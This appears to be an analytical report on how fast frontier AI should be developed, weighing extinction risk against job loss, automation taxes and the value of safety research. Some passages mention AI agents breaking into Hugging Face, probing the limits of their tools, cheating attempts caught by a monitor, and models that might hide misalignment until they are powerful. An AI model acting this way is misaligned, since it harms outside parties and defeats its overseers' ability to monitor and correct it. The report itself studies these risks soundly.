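People who die during a delay may not have consented to it either. A 70-year-old with cancer could reasonably object if healthy 30-year-olds voted to make her wait. But a surgeon needs permission to operate, and doesn't need it to leave a patient alone, even if the patient will die without surgery. Although no policy will have everyone's agreement, most people apply a similar rule to other dangerous acts, which puts the burden of getting consent on those who want to launch.

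Consent and the value of future generations affect how much risk reduction is needed to justify a delay, but not how much a delay would achieve. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% and a year of safety work removes a twentieth of it, or 0.5 percentage points. That is less than the 0.68 points needed if only present lives count and AI would prevent every death. It is enough if extinction is at least twice as bad as the deaths of everyone alive, since the break-even is then at most 0.34 points. If a year of delay removes none of the risk, waiting is not justified on either view, and people who still think the risk is too high should oppose building superintelligence at all.

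## Is job loss a reason to slow frontier development?

Seven in ten Americans think AI will make it harder for people to find work, and nearly a third fear for their own jobs, according to *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse*, an Economist editorial carried by Hindustan Times. These fears are a reason to slow frontier development only if AI is taking jobs, or soon will, and if slowing down is a good way to protect people.

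### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence comes from a Stanford paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month, up to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to language models.

They found no sign of widespread job loss. Employment in their sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

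Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs is now 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the rest, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The gap opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people into these jobs, not because more young workers left or lost them. The shortfall is largest where people use AI to do a task for them, and there is no similar pattern where they use it as an aid.

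The fall is still small relative to the whole workforce. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and a little over half of them started out in exposed jobs. An 11% fall in these young workers' exposed jobs amounts to fewer than 1 in 150 of all jobs in the sample.

### Is AI to blame?

Many of the jobs that AI can do can also be done from home. Software developers rank near the top on both counts, and electricians near the bottom. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that this overlap has led economists to blame AI for an effect of remote work. Beginners are harder to supervise and teach when they are rarely in the same room, so firms that have gone remote have a reason to prefer experienced people.

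Lambert and Schindler tested this with 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the US, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Taken separately, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the share of new hires going to junior workers. (This compares occupations two standard deviations apart in exposure.) When they included both in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero. Firms that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 also later hired relatively fewer juniors.

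Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran a similar check using Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work, and the gap they had found mostly remained. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth, after they adjusted for other differences between the occupations.

| What the comparison allows for | Shortfall in the most exposed jobs |
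| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 18 points |
| Exposure to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points, not statistically significant |

The two teams measured different things over different periods, which may explain part of the disagreement. Lambert and Schindler looked at how firms divided new hires between junior and senior workers, using data that end in 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted how many young people had jobs, with data up to mid-2026.

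Allowing for education changes the result more than allowing for remote work does, but this is hard to interpret. The market for graduates may be weak for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI is good at the kind of work graduates do, so allowing for education may also remove part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure. They did find a similar divergence among jobs that don't require a degree. With all the adjustments included, the 95% range for the shortfall runs from about 19 points to slightly below zero, so the data are compatible with a large effect and with none.

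The timing suggests that AI didn't start the decline in junior hiring. Harvard economist David Deming told OPB in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that the decline began about six months before ChatGPT came out. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* cites a Census Bureau survey in which 3.7% of firms reported using AI in September 2023. But staff may use AI without their employer reporting it, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys from 2024 and 2025 that put use among American workers at close to half.

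Others blame the sharp rise in interest rates. Economic Innovation Group's *Looking for the Ladder* makes that case against an earlier version of the Stanford paper. That explanation looks weaker now, because the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and the table shows that allowing for interest rates barely changes the gap.

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of their new results, Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the patterns descriptive and say they can't yet tell how much of them AI caused. They found a larger gap in the ADP data than in national surveys. I can't confidently name a single cause, but something other than AI probably started the decline, and AI is a more plausible cause of the widening since 2025.

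### Recent graduates and the newest studies

A gap in exposed jobs doesn't have to raise unemployment, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take another job. SIEPR put unemployment among new graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, 1.6 percentage points higher than three years before. But the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* found that unemployment had also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in exposed jobs. Fairlie and Wu's 2026 study of recent US graduates found no significant rise in their unemployment relative to that of other workers.

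*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) describes that study and other recent work, which is just as mixed. In Germany, Arntz and colleagues found lower employment of people in their twenties in exposed jobs, but the difference was not significant after they accounted for remote work and the recession. Across 110 economies, Ando and colleagues found that advertisements for exposed jobs had fallen since ChatGPT's release, but the fall was not significantly larger for junior posts.

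Rost and Stephany also asked managers at 1,435 German firms about their plans. The managers expected AI to reduce hiring of both junior and experienced staff over the next two years, with a bigger reduction for juniors. In an experiment within the survey, managers asked about work that needs judgement and knowledge of the context were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a junior than those asked about routine work, by about half a point on a five-point scale. Stated plans are weaker evidence than payroll data, but the experiment suggests that the difficulty of their work protects many beginners, and more capable models could erode that protection.

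Early job losses may also make AI's eventual net effect on employment look worse than it will be. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) draws on the history of American firms since 1978 to explain why job losses show up before job creation.

### What losing a job costs

People who lose their jobs often earn less for years, even after they find new work. In a 2011 study, Steven Davis and Till von Wachter followed American men who had lost steady jobs in mass layoffs. The present value of their lost earnings was about 1.4 years of previous pay if national unemployment was below 6% at the time, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. For someone earning $60,000 a year, that is about $84,000 or $168,000.

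Slower changes can also hurt workers. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2023) cites research finding that, by 2007, the wages of Americans who held routine jobs in 1985 had fallen 16% relative to those of similar workers in other occupations.

These figures cover people who already had jobs, while the Stanford data mainly cover people firms never hired. Lambert and Schindler point out that workers build their skills in early jobs, so a long slump in junior hiring can hurt a whole cohort and leave firms short of experienced staff later.

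### Why firms might automate too quickly

Suppose a firm replaces a bookkeeper with software. She needs two years to retrain and will then earn nearly as much as before. If she could borrow against her future wages, she could spread the loss over the rest of her career. Banks rarely lend on those terms, so she has to cut her spending severely while she retrains.

Beraja and Zorzi (2023) model this problem in *Inefficient Automation*. The firm weighs the cost of the software today against years of savings, but ignores that the bookkeeper's losses come early, when she can least afford them. Firms therefore automate faster than is efficient, and a government should slow them down even if it doesn't care about inequality. It wouldn't need to if it could fully make up for the loans displaced workers can't get by paying them directly.

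One proposal is a tax on automation that starts at roughly 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to about zero by year 25. With the tax, half of the eventual automation would take 22 years instead of 15. Workers in automated jobs would gain the equivalent of 0.80% of their consumption, while other workers would lose 0.19% and new generations would lose 0.08%. The overall gain would be 0.20%, or about $80 a year for someone who consumes $40,000.

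That number is not robust. In a 2022 version of Beraja and Zorzi's *Inefficient Automation*, the gain was 4%, twenty times as large. The published paper's abstract still recommends slowing automation on efficiency grounds, so the direction of the result has stayed the same even though its size has changed.

Lehr and Restrepo also assume that workers adjust slowly, but they focus on how the losses are distributed. In their model, a new technology lowers wages in some jobs and workers gradually move to others, leaving everyone better off in the long run. They fit the model to the automation of routine jobs in the US, where they estimate that only 2.7% of affected workers moved out each year. At that rate, half of them would still be in those jobs after about 26 years.

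| | Beraja and Zorzi | Lehr and Restrepo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reason for the tax | Displaced workers can't borrow enough | Displaced workers bear most of the short-run loss |
| Tax in the first decade | 5%, rising to 7% | 10–12.5% |
| Later tax | About zero by year 25 | 4% after 35 years in the least gradual case |
| Effect on displaced workers | A gain of 0.80% | A loss of less than 2%, instead of 6–8% |

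*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) gives a different reason to tax automation. Workers who lose their pay buy less, which reduces every firm's sales. If ten equal firms share a market, each bears only a tenth of the sales lost through its automation and ignores the rest. The proposed tax would charge each firm for the other nine tenths. Governments would need to know how much each firm automates, which is difficult, though records of AI purchases may help.

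### A tax does something slower research can't

All three models support slowing the use of automation in workplaces, but none shows that researchers should invent it more slowly. Lehr and Restrepo's results suggest the opposite.

Suppose a machine can do for $60 what a worker does for $100. In the model, competition pushes the worker's wage down to $60. A $20 tax on the machine would hold the wage at $80, and the government could return the $20 to households. Slower research that left the machine costing $80 would protect the wage equally well, but the extra $20 would be spent on running a worse machine, leaving no revenue to return to households.

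Lehr and Restrepo find that faster technological progress is always beneficial once the best tax is in place. Without a tax, slowing progress can do good or harm, depending on the circumstances. For routine jobs, they estimate that slowing it brings no gain even without a tax.

This is good evidence that job loss calls mainly for remedies other than slowing development, but it concerns a technology that spread over decades. The models also assume that displaced workers have other jobs to move to. AI might affect many office jobs at once, including those a bookkeeper would otherwise have retrained for.

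### When would a slower frontier protect workers?

Whether job loss is a reason to slow frontier development depends a great deal on how long new capabilities take to reach workplaces. If firms need ten years to fit a new model into their work, they are still catching up with models that already exist, and it would be a long time before a year's pause at the frontier saved many jobs. If they need six months, the pace of job loss depends largely on the pace of frontier development.

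For most of the economy, the long lag currently looks more likely. The Economist, in an editorial republished by Mint, notes that electricity took 40 to 50 years to raise productivity on factory floors because owners had to redesign their plants. It also reports that America has gained 3 million white-collar jobs since ChatGPT's launch. But electricity might be a poor guide to an AI that could do everything a remote employee does. Such an AI might require much less redesign, since a firm could give it the same instructions and accounts as a new employee.

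Slowing frontier development is also more attractive if governments can't use better tools. Taxing automation requires monitoring millions of firms, while limiting frontier development requires monitoring only the few companies that build the models. Even a country whose firms buy their AI from abroad can tax its use, but a government too slow or divided to pass such a tax might find it easier to agree on limits for a handful of developers.

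Even then, the delay would have to be long. At the rate Lehr and Restrepo estimate, a two-year delay would give about 5% of affected workers time to move, and only if they knew in advance which jobs to leave. The measures developers were discussing in late 2026 would delay AI by weeks or months, which might be useful for fixing a safety problem but would give a bookkeeper very little time to change careers.

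### Slow down or prepare?

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, says he would support slowing innovation so that society can adapt, according to Mint. The best argument for this is that people can't retrain for a job market that changes again before they finish. Many things besides jobs would also have to adapt, such as schools and courts, and money can't easily compensate for disruption to them.

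The Economist thinks asking developers everywhere to stop is a fantasy while the commercial and geopolitical rewards for leading are so large. It would use the lag between invention and adoption to find out who is most at risk and help them. In the Hindustan Times editorial, it recommends wage insurance, which covers part of the lost income when someone has to take a worse-paid job, and Danish-style programmes that help people train and find work. To pay for this, governments could tax unusually high profits, land and natural resources. The Economist argues that these reforms would be worthwhile whatever AI does, which is a considerable advantage when nobody knows how many jobs will go.

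In *Betting on Humans*, Leicht and Ball object to measures that freeze today's labour market, such as bans on automation, compulsory reviews before layoffs and job guarantees. They cite evidence that strict employment protection in Europe has held back innovation and the movement of workers between industries. They also think the early stages of mass displacement would look much like ordinary economic change, so governments can't yet tell which they face.

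Leicht and Ball's argument works well against permanent protection. It is weaker against a tax that fades out as workers change jobs, since the tax's purpose is to help them do so. It also doesn't show that a temporary slowdown would be harmful, though they would probably worry that it wouldn't stay temporary.

Preparing workers has weaknesses, some of which The Economist admits. Perhaps 2 million Americans lost their jobs to Chinese competition between 1999 and 2011, no more than employers lay off in a typical month, yet efforts to help workers adjust to trade did not prevent a political backlash. If AI eventually did all the work, retraining would be pointless and people would need another source of income. For that reason, a Financial Times column in The Irish Times argues that a good part of the extra income and wealth from AI must be shared. Slower frontier development could give governments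 more time to arrange this, but a country that did nothing with it would face the same job losses later.

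## Why might tail risk count for more than labour disruption in setting the pace?

Job loss and catastrophe differ in five ways that matter for how fast developers should go: how large the harm is, whether people can recover, whether the winners can compensate the losers, whether another remedy works better than slowing down, and whether warning comes in time to act on it. Catastrophe gives the stronger reason for caution on most of these. That doesn't yet show that developers should slow down, because a slower pace might do little to prevent catastrophe.

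### Putting a price on both harms

American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. This implies that sparing someone a 1 in 1,000 chance of death is worth about $10,000. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) applies the same figure to AI. Avoiding a 1% chance that AI kills everyone is then worth $100,000 a person, more than the American economy produces per person in a year.

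Job loss can be measured on the same scale. Suppose a tenth of workers lose their jobs to AI, and each loses 1.4 years' earnings, as laid-off American men did when unemployment was low. The average loss across all workers is 0.14 years' pay, or about $9,100 if average pay is $65,000. A 0.09% chance of death has the same dollar value. The table repeats the calculation for worse cases.

| Share of workers who lose jobs | Loss for each of them | Average loss per worker | Chance of death that costs the same |
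| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.4 years' pay | $9,100 | 0.09% |
| 10% | 2.8 years' pay | $18,200 | 0.18% |
| 50% | 2.8 years' pay | $91,000 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 20 years' pay | $1.3 million | 13% |

By this calculation, even if half of all workers lost nearly three years' pay each, the harm would be no worse than a 1 in 110 chance of extinction. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at several percent should therefore consider it much the larger harm, but if they put it below 1 in 10,000, they should worry more about job loss, even in the mildest case.

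In the last row, AI ends paid work for everyone, and nobody gets any other income. That would be as bad as a 13% chance of extinction. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports only that Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, so his estimate could be above or below 13%. But the machines would still be producing goods, so most of the lost $1.3 million would go to their owners and customers. Sharing it out would be a political problem, possibly a very hard one. The method is also least reliable here, because the $10 million figure comes from how people treat small risks, and hardly anyone could pay $1 million to avoid a large one.

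The sum leaves out a lot, and the omissions bias it in both directions. Losing a job can damage someone's health and self-respect as well as their income, and young people whom firms never hire don't appear in the layoff figures. The losses are also concentrated. If each displaced worker had to cut spending by 35% for four years, the loss in welfare, with risk aversion of 2, would be about one and a half times the dollar figure. The matching risk of death in the first row would rise from 0.09% to 0.14%.

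But only about half of Americans have jobs, while extinction would kill everyone. Averaged over the whole population, the loss in the first row falls to about $4,400 and the matching risk to 0.04%. Counting future generations would lower that risk further. In one of Jones's examples, caring about a single future generation as large as the present one triples the value of what extinction would destroy.

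Jones's best evidence that people accept trade-offs like this is the response to Covid-19. The disease had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and Americans cut back their activity so much that the economy lost nearly 4% of GDP. Much of that was lost work, so people accepted severe labour disruption to save lives. Jones doesn't rely heavily on the analogy, and he notes that few people think 4% was the ideal amount.

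### Recovery, compensation and warning

Tail risk might count for more because extinction is permanent, while people can usually adapt to losing work. A laid-off worker may earn less for years, and a town that loses its main employer may never be the same, but most people find other work, and their children can train for different jobs. The contrast is partly a matter of definition, since a loss of human control counts as a catastrophe only if it lasts. An AI disaster that people could repair would count for less by this reasoning.

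If automation makes a country richer, the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, but extinction would leave nobody to compensate. The winners often don't pay, though, and a displaced worker gains nothing from compensation she could have received but didn't. A country with a poor record of compensating displaced workers therefore has less reason to treat job loss as the manageable problem.

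Taxes on automation and wage insurance address job loss more directly than slower research does. Whether slowing down is the best remedy for catastrophe is less clear. Jones assumes that developers will build advanced AI, asks how much society should spend on making it safe, and ends by wondering whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research. If that spending could make AI as safe as delay would, without holding back new medicines, it would be the better choice. The case for delay must be that more money can't speed up some safety work, or that researchers have to finish it before the next model exists.

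The two harms also differ greatly in how much warning they give. Payroll records reveal job losses within months, and firms take years to reorganise, so governments can respond while most of the harm is still to come. A dangerous model might give no warning. *Automation and its Discontents* (Sterri and Skjelbred, 2025) repeats an old worry that a misaligned model could behave well until it was powerful enough to stop pretending. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't wait, which is some evidence against this. But OpenAI missed or misjudged early signs of their behaviour, so a warning isn't always enough.

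Several prominent people with economic backgrounds have put safety ahead of jobs for similar reasons. The Financial Times column in The Irish Times calls worries about jobs and income legitimate, but bases its case for a slowdown on risks that are "unknown, perhaps huge, and also hard to contain". It notes that former US Treasury secretaries Hank Paulson and Robert Rubin also focused on safety when they called for a US-China treaty on AI.

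### How much does a month of delay help?

A large harm is a weak reason to slow down if slowing down barely reduces it, so the pace should depend on how much of each harm an extra month would prevent.

Suppose the chance of extinction is 1%, which we value as a loss of $100,000 per person, and job losses will cost $9,100 per person. If workers move to other work at the rate they left routine jobs in the past, a month's delay gives about 0.2% of those affected time to do so. That is worth $18 per person, generously assuming that a month's delay at the frontier reaches workplaces in full and that everyone who moves avoids the whole loss. The month's value for safety depends on what researchers do with it.

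| What happens in the extra month | Value of lower tail risk | Value of fewer job losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers remove 1% of the tail risk; 0.2% of affected workers move | $1,000 | $18 |
| Researchers remove 0.01% of the tail risk; 0.2% of affected workers move | $10 | $18 |
| Researchers remove 0.01% of the tail risk; 2% of affected workers move | $10 | $182 |

In the last two rows, the job losses are the better reason for delay, even though catastrophe is still 11 times as bad. This could happen if safety researchers had run out of useful things to do with current models, or if most of the danger came from a rival who wasn't slowing down.

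Even so, with a 1% risk and workers moving at the slower rate, a month's delay has to remove only about one part in 5,500 of the tail risk to do more good through safety than through jobs. To be worthwhile overall, its benefits must also outweigh the deaths AI would have prevented during the delay. If AI would prevent one death in ten, that loss is about $625 a person, valuing every death equally. Only the first row shows a larger benefit.

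Jones's model has a similar logic, with dollars in place of months. In his main case, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. On these assumptions, society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The amount is large because, by his rough calculation, the first dollar buys about three dollars' worth of safety.

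If the risk is only 0.1%, the first dollar spent on reducing it brings about 30 cents of benefit, so it is best to spend nothing. So a risk about as costly as a tenth of workers losing their jobs might not be worth paying to reduce if the only methods are this expensive. Spending nothing is also best at a 1% risk if the methods are five times less effective.

Nobody knows how effective safety research is. Jones ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, and the best level of spending on it averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs. He told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was. The model is more useful for showing what the answer depends on. Two people who agree that catastrophe is the larger harm can still disagree about the pace if one thinks safety research is working and the other doesn't.

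### Are these comparisons fair to workers?

Economists can count lost jobs, while estimates of extinction risk involve a lot of guesswork. The comparison already allows for some of this difference by treating the job losses as certain and the catastrophe as improbable. But the documented losses are much smaller than those in the table, so the loss of a tenth of all jobs is also a forecast. If it has a 50% chance of happening, the matching risk of death falls by half, to about 0.045%.

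I find the objection about fairness harder to answer. The losses fall on particular people, such as a 50-year-old bookkeeper who had no say, while others get richer. Some philosophers think we should compare people's complaints one by one instead of adding them up. A worker who loses $91,000 has a far stronger complaint than anyone who faces a 0.1% chance of death, if we value that risk at $10,000. On this view, job loss is the more serious wrong until the chance of death reaches about 0.9%. Above that, the catastrophic risk, which nobody chose either, gives everyone, including the bookkeeper, a stronger complaint than job loss gives any worker.

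Her complaint is mainly against the people who keep the gains from automation. Compensating her would largely address it, but delaying the next model by six weeks would not. Fairness is therefore a good reason to arrange compensation early, but a weaker reason for developers to slow down.

### Could job loss itself lead to catastrophe?

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) doubt that tail risk and labour disruption are separate harms, though this report has treated them separately so far. They argue that people could lose control of civilisation because institutions stopped needing them, even if no AI system plotted to take control.

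On one account, economies and governments serve people fairly well today because they depend on people. Consumers do about 70% of the spending in the American economy, and workers have received about 60% of its income for over a century. People have money largely because firms need their work, and firms make things people want in order to earn that money. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given them a reason to provide schools and political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who might refuse an order.

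If AI can do all this work better and more cheaply than people, competition pushes firms and governments to use it, and those that keep people in charge fall behind. Governments funded by taxes on AI companies have less reason to listen to citizens, much as some oil-rich states can ignore people they don't need to tax. People also can't rely on one institution to restrain another, because companies can use their AI profits to influence laws and public opinion.

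In the milder version, people live comfortably on dividends or a basic income but have little influence over the economy. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy, and they can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

If that argument is right, job loss does much worse on the five tests. The damage would be permanent, and rapid growth and low crime could hide it until it was too late. Compensation might also fail, because a government that no longer needed its citizens' work could stop paying their allowance.

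Kulveit and colleagues' argument is far more convincing for an economy that hardly needs people than for one in which a tenth of workers have lost their jobs. Pensioners do little paid work, yet in many democracies they vote in large numbers and governments look after them. Norway has remained democratic despite its oil wealth, though it had strong institutions before it found the oil. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that both examples come from countries that still run on human labour, and that no modern state has yet run without it. That seems right to me, but it means there is little evidence about how a state that didn't need human labour would behave.

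It is also unclear how much slowing frontier development would help. Their scenario doesn't require sudden jumps in capability, only better AI that keeps spreading. *Why do we need social singularity?*, a 2026 critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. A slowdown of a few weeks wouldn't break that assumption, though one lasting decades would. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path from widespread AI use to people who can't afford to live, and concludes that society would have to manage much of the risk later, through how it adopts AI and meets people's needs.

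Mass unemployment could also lead to disaster more quickly. Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that it might leave more people who are skilled, angry and willing to misuse AI, bring authoritarian governments to power, and raise the risk of nuclear war by increasing international tension. All of this is possible, but they don't estimate how much it would add to the risk of disaster.

These arguments make labour disruption more important, though not as an independent reason for a slower pace. Job loss would matter most because it could cause a catastrophe, so tail risk would still be the main reason for caution. But governments could not safely leave workers' problems until later.

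### Which fear matters more to voters?

Job fears seem to be more common than fears for human survival, though both are widespread. In an October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of registered voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, and 62% said it could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk (CNA, *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*). In June, more than half of Americans feared that AI could put someone in their household out of work (CNA, *Half of Americans fear AI*).

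The gap disappears when pollsters ask what the government should do. In a September survey by the polling centre AP-NORC, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to give high priority to protecting workers, and about as many wanted the same priority for keeping AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both parties agreed on each. Almost two-thirds of adults thought AI was developing too fast, but that figure doesn't show which harm they had in mind.

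People may also find it easier to imagine losing a job than human extinction. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that job loss was his main worry, and that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway day and night. When he talked about AI killing everyone, he mentioned the film *Terminator* and said there was nothing he could do about it (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

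Voters may support a slowdown for the sake of safety as well as jobs. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of Americans wanted AI companies to be required to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. All these polls came before the midterm elections in November, and they measure opinions, which often have little effect on how people vote.

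### Should campaigners use anger over jobs to win a ban?

Sterri and Skjelbred think anger over automation could stop frontier development altogether. They start from a paper by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who suggested that preventing small AI accidents might make people complacent, and that it might be better to let some happen and use them to win support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred object that this would knowingly expose people to harm, and that the accidents might come too late or not at all. They would rather use job losses, which are harder for companies to dismiss as a technical fault and could bring labour movements together across borders.

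Sterri and Skjelbred's plan works only if the losses come quickly. If they came slowly, workers would find new jobs, governments would make concessions, and people who lost out would blame themselves. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that campaigners might have to support faster automation and oppose measures that soften it, such as labour protections, taxes on AI deployment and a universal basic income. They write that "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion."

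They admit that this is ethically dubious, but consider it more acceptable than exploiting accidents. They argue that society generally lets firms replace workers with machines, largely because automation makes almost everyone better off in the long run. But that defence doesn't fit their plan, because if workers suffer so that campaigners can win a ban on more advanced AI, the ban may prevent many of the long-run gains that were supposed to justify the suffering.

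The plan also uses people as a means to someone else's end. A union that campaigns against automation to protect its members' jobs is acting for them, but a campaigner who opposes wage insurance to make those members angrier is harming them in order to use them, even if the aim is to save their lives. Most of them would surely object if they found out, so secrecy is a practical problem too, and Sterri and Skjelbred have already published the plan in a journal. They recognise that nobody who had helped to speed up automation could credibly lead a revolt against it, and suggest that some campaigners could encourage automation while others organised the workers. Even then, the plan would probably collapse if people learned of it.

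Sterri and Skjelbred's timing is also doubtful. They expect mass automation to arrive before models that could threaten humanity, because investors need to see profits before they pay for the next model. So far, the opposite has happened. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while payroll data still showed no widespread job losses, and investors kept funding new models without waiting for most of the economy to automate.

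An open alliance would avoid the worst of these problems, and campaigns often bring together people with different motives. People worried about catastrophe could support wage insurance, unions could support safety rules, and both could say honestly why they wanted a slower pace.

The alliance might not last, though, because the two sides need different things. Workers could be satisfied with limits on what firms may automate, but Sterri and Skjelbred themselves think a ban on deployment would probably not stop research into more powerful systems. Investors could keep funding that research, hoping the ban would end, and if it did, firms could suddenly start using far more capable models than before. A ban won by labour movements could also hold up alignment research if workers came to see that research as a step towards the machines that would replace them.

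## Does slower development make AI safer?

When people called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought they had no good answer to the question "what would you do with the extra time?" He thought the models of that time were too weak to be worth studying, but he says current ones offer almost endless insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

The incidents of 2026 support him to some extent, since researchers can now study models that deceive people and attack strangers. But being able to study these models doesn't guarantee that the research will succeed. A slower pace makes AI safer only if safety research reduces the danger by more than the waiting adds to it.

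### How productive is safety research?

In August 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), which describes an experiment in which AI agents did safety research. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to fix ten known failures in small models, including deception, reward hacking and telling users what they want to hear. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training the small model, looked at the model's score and tried again. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours and shared their results.

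The agents' methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. The best methods also helped on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150.

On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while six experienced researchers closed 20%. This comparison favours the agents, because the human figure is an average over all six researchers' proposals, while a run's score is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents' best method did only about 20% better than the best human proposal. The human researchers also couldn't test and revise their ideas, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

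Another experiment matters more for the future, when developers may need AI to align models more capable than itself. Anthropic had the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

Earlier work supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) found that agents outperformed human researchers in studying how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduced an agent that reduces failures such as political bias with very little human help.

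These results are encouraging for failures that researchers can already measure. Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly because they could judge each fix by a benchmark instead of relying on fallible human judgement. There is no such score for supervising an AI that is cleverer than its supervisors. Anthropic also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, and it was during further training that OpenAI's agents learned to probe the limits of their tools. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts of the agents' research.

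Researchers also have to find a failure before they can fix it. After intrusions by its own models, Anthropic found that the biased reasoning behind these incidents had become less common in its newer models, probably because of changes in training. But its pre-release checks had not revealed such severe misalignment. So extra time is more certain to help with known problems than with undiscovered ones.

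These scores don't measure how much a month of research lowers the chance of catastrophe, and Li Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured it. Closing 85% of the gap on a test of deception could remove most of the danger from a future model, or hardly any.

Carlsmith argues that even if AIs do nearly all the alignment work, the amount of time they have still matters. If they work quickly, each month of delay improves safety more, but developers need fewer months.

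### The danger of staying and the danger of moving

The hazard rate is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given month or year, if it hasn't happened already. A hazard rate of 1% a month adds up to 12% over a year, which means a probability of about 11%. (The probability is slightly lower because only the first catastrophe counts.)

State hazard is the danger of keeping and using existing models, and it builds up for as long as AI stays at that level of capability. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a higher level, for example by training a model whose properties nobody yet knows. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares them to the risks a mountaineer runs on each day spent high up and on each stretch climbed.

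Slowing AI development without learning anything useful along the way prolongs exposure to risk and leaves the number of risky advances unchanged. The figures below are for an invented company that makes 12 advances, either one a month or one every two months. In the left-hand pair of columns, the state hazard (the risk from time passing) is 0.2% a month and each advance adds 2%. In the right-hand pair, both are 1%.

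| Hazard removed by safety research each month | Mostly step hazard: 12 months | Mostly step hazard: 24 months | More state hazard: 12 months | More state hazard: 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23% | 25% | 21% | 30% |
| 5% | 18% | 16% | 17% | 19% |
| 10% | 15% | 11% | 13% | 13% |

With no safety progress, the slower company is more likely to cause a catastrophe in both cases. When most of the danger comes from the steps, removing 5% of the hazard each month is enough to make slowing down worthwhile. When staying put is more dangerous than the steps, even removing 10% a month only lowers the slower company's risk to that of the faster one.

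The left-hand case looks closer to the present. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, so a few more months with models like those should add little danger. That may not remain true. People who wait until models are very dangerous before slowing down could prolong the period when the risk is greatest.

The table is also based on the assumption that a step is equally dangerous at any speed, which may be wrong. OpenAI resumed testing within days of its agents crashing a shared service, and the agents soon had a new message board. With more time to investigate, staff might have found out what the agents were doing. If rushed steps are more dangerous, slowing down reduces step hazard even without new safety research.

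### Could faster progress be safer?

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses the idea of state hazard to argue for speed. In its simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. If technology never becomes safe enough, a catastrophe will eventually happen at any speed. If it does become safe enough, faster development shortens the dangerous period before that point.

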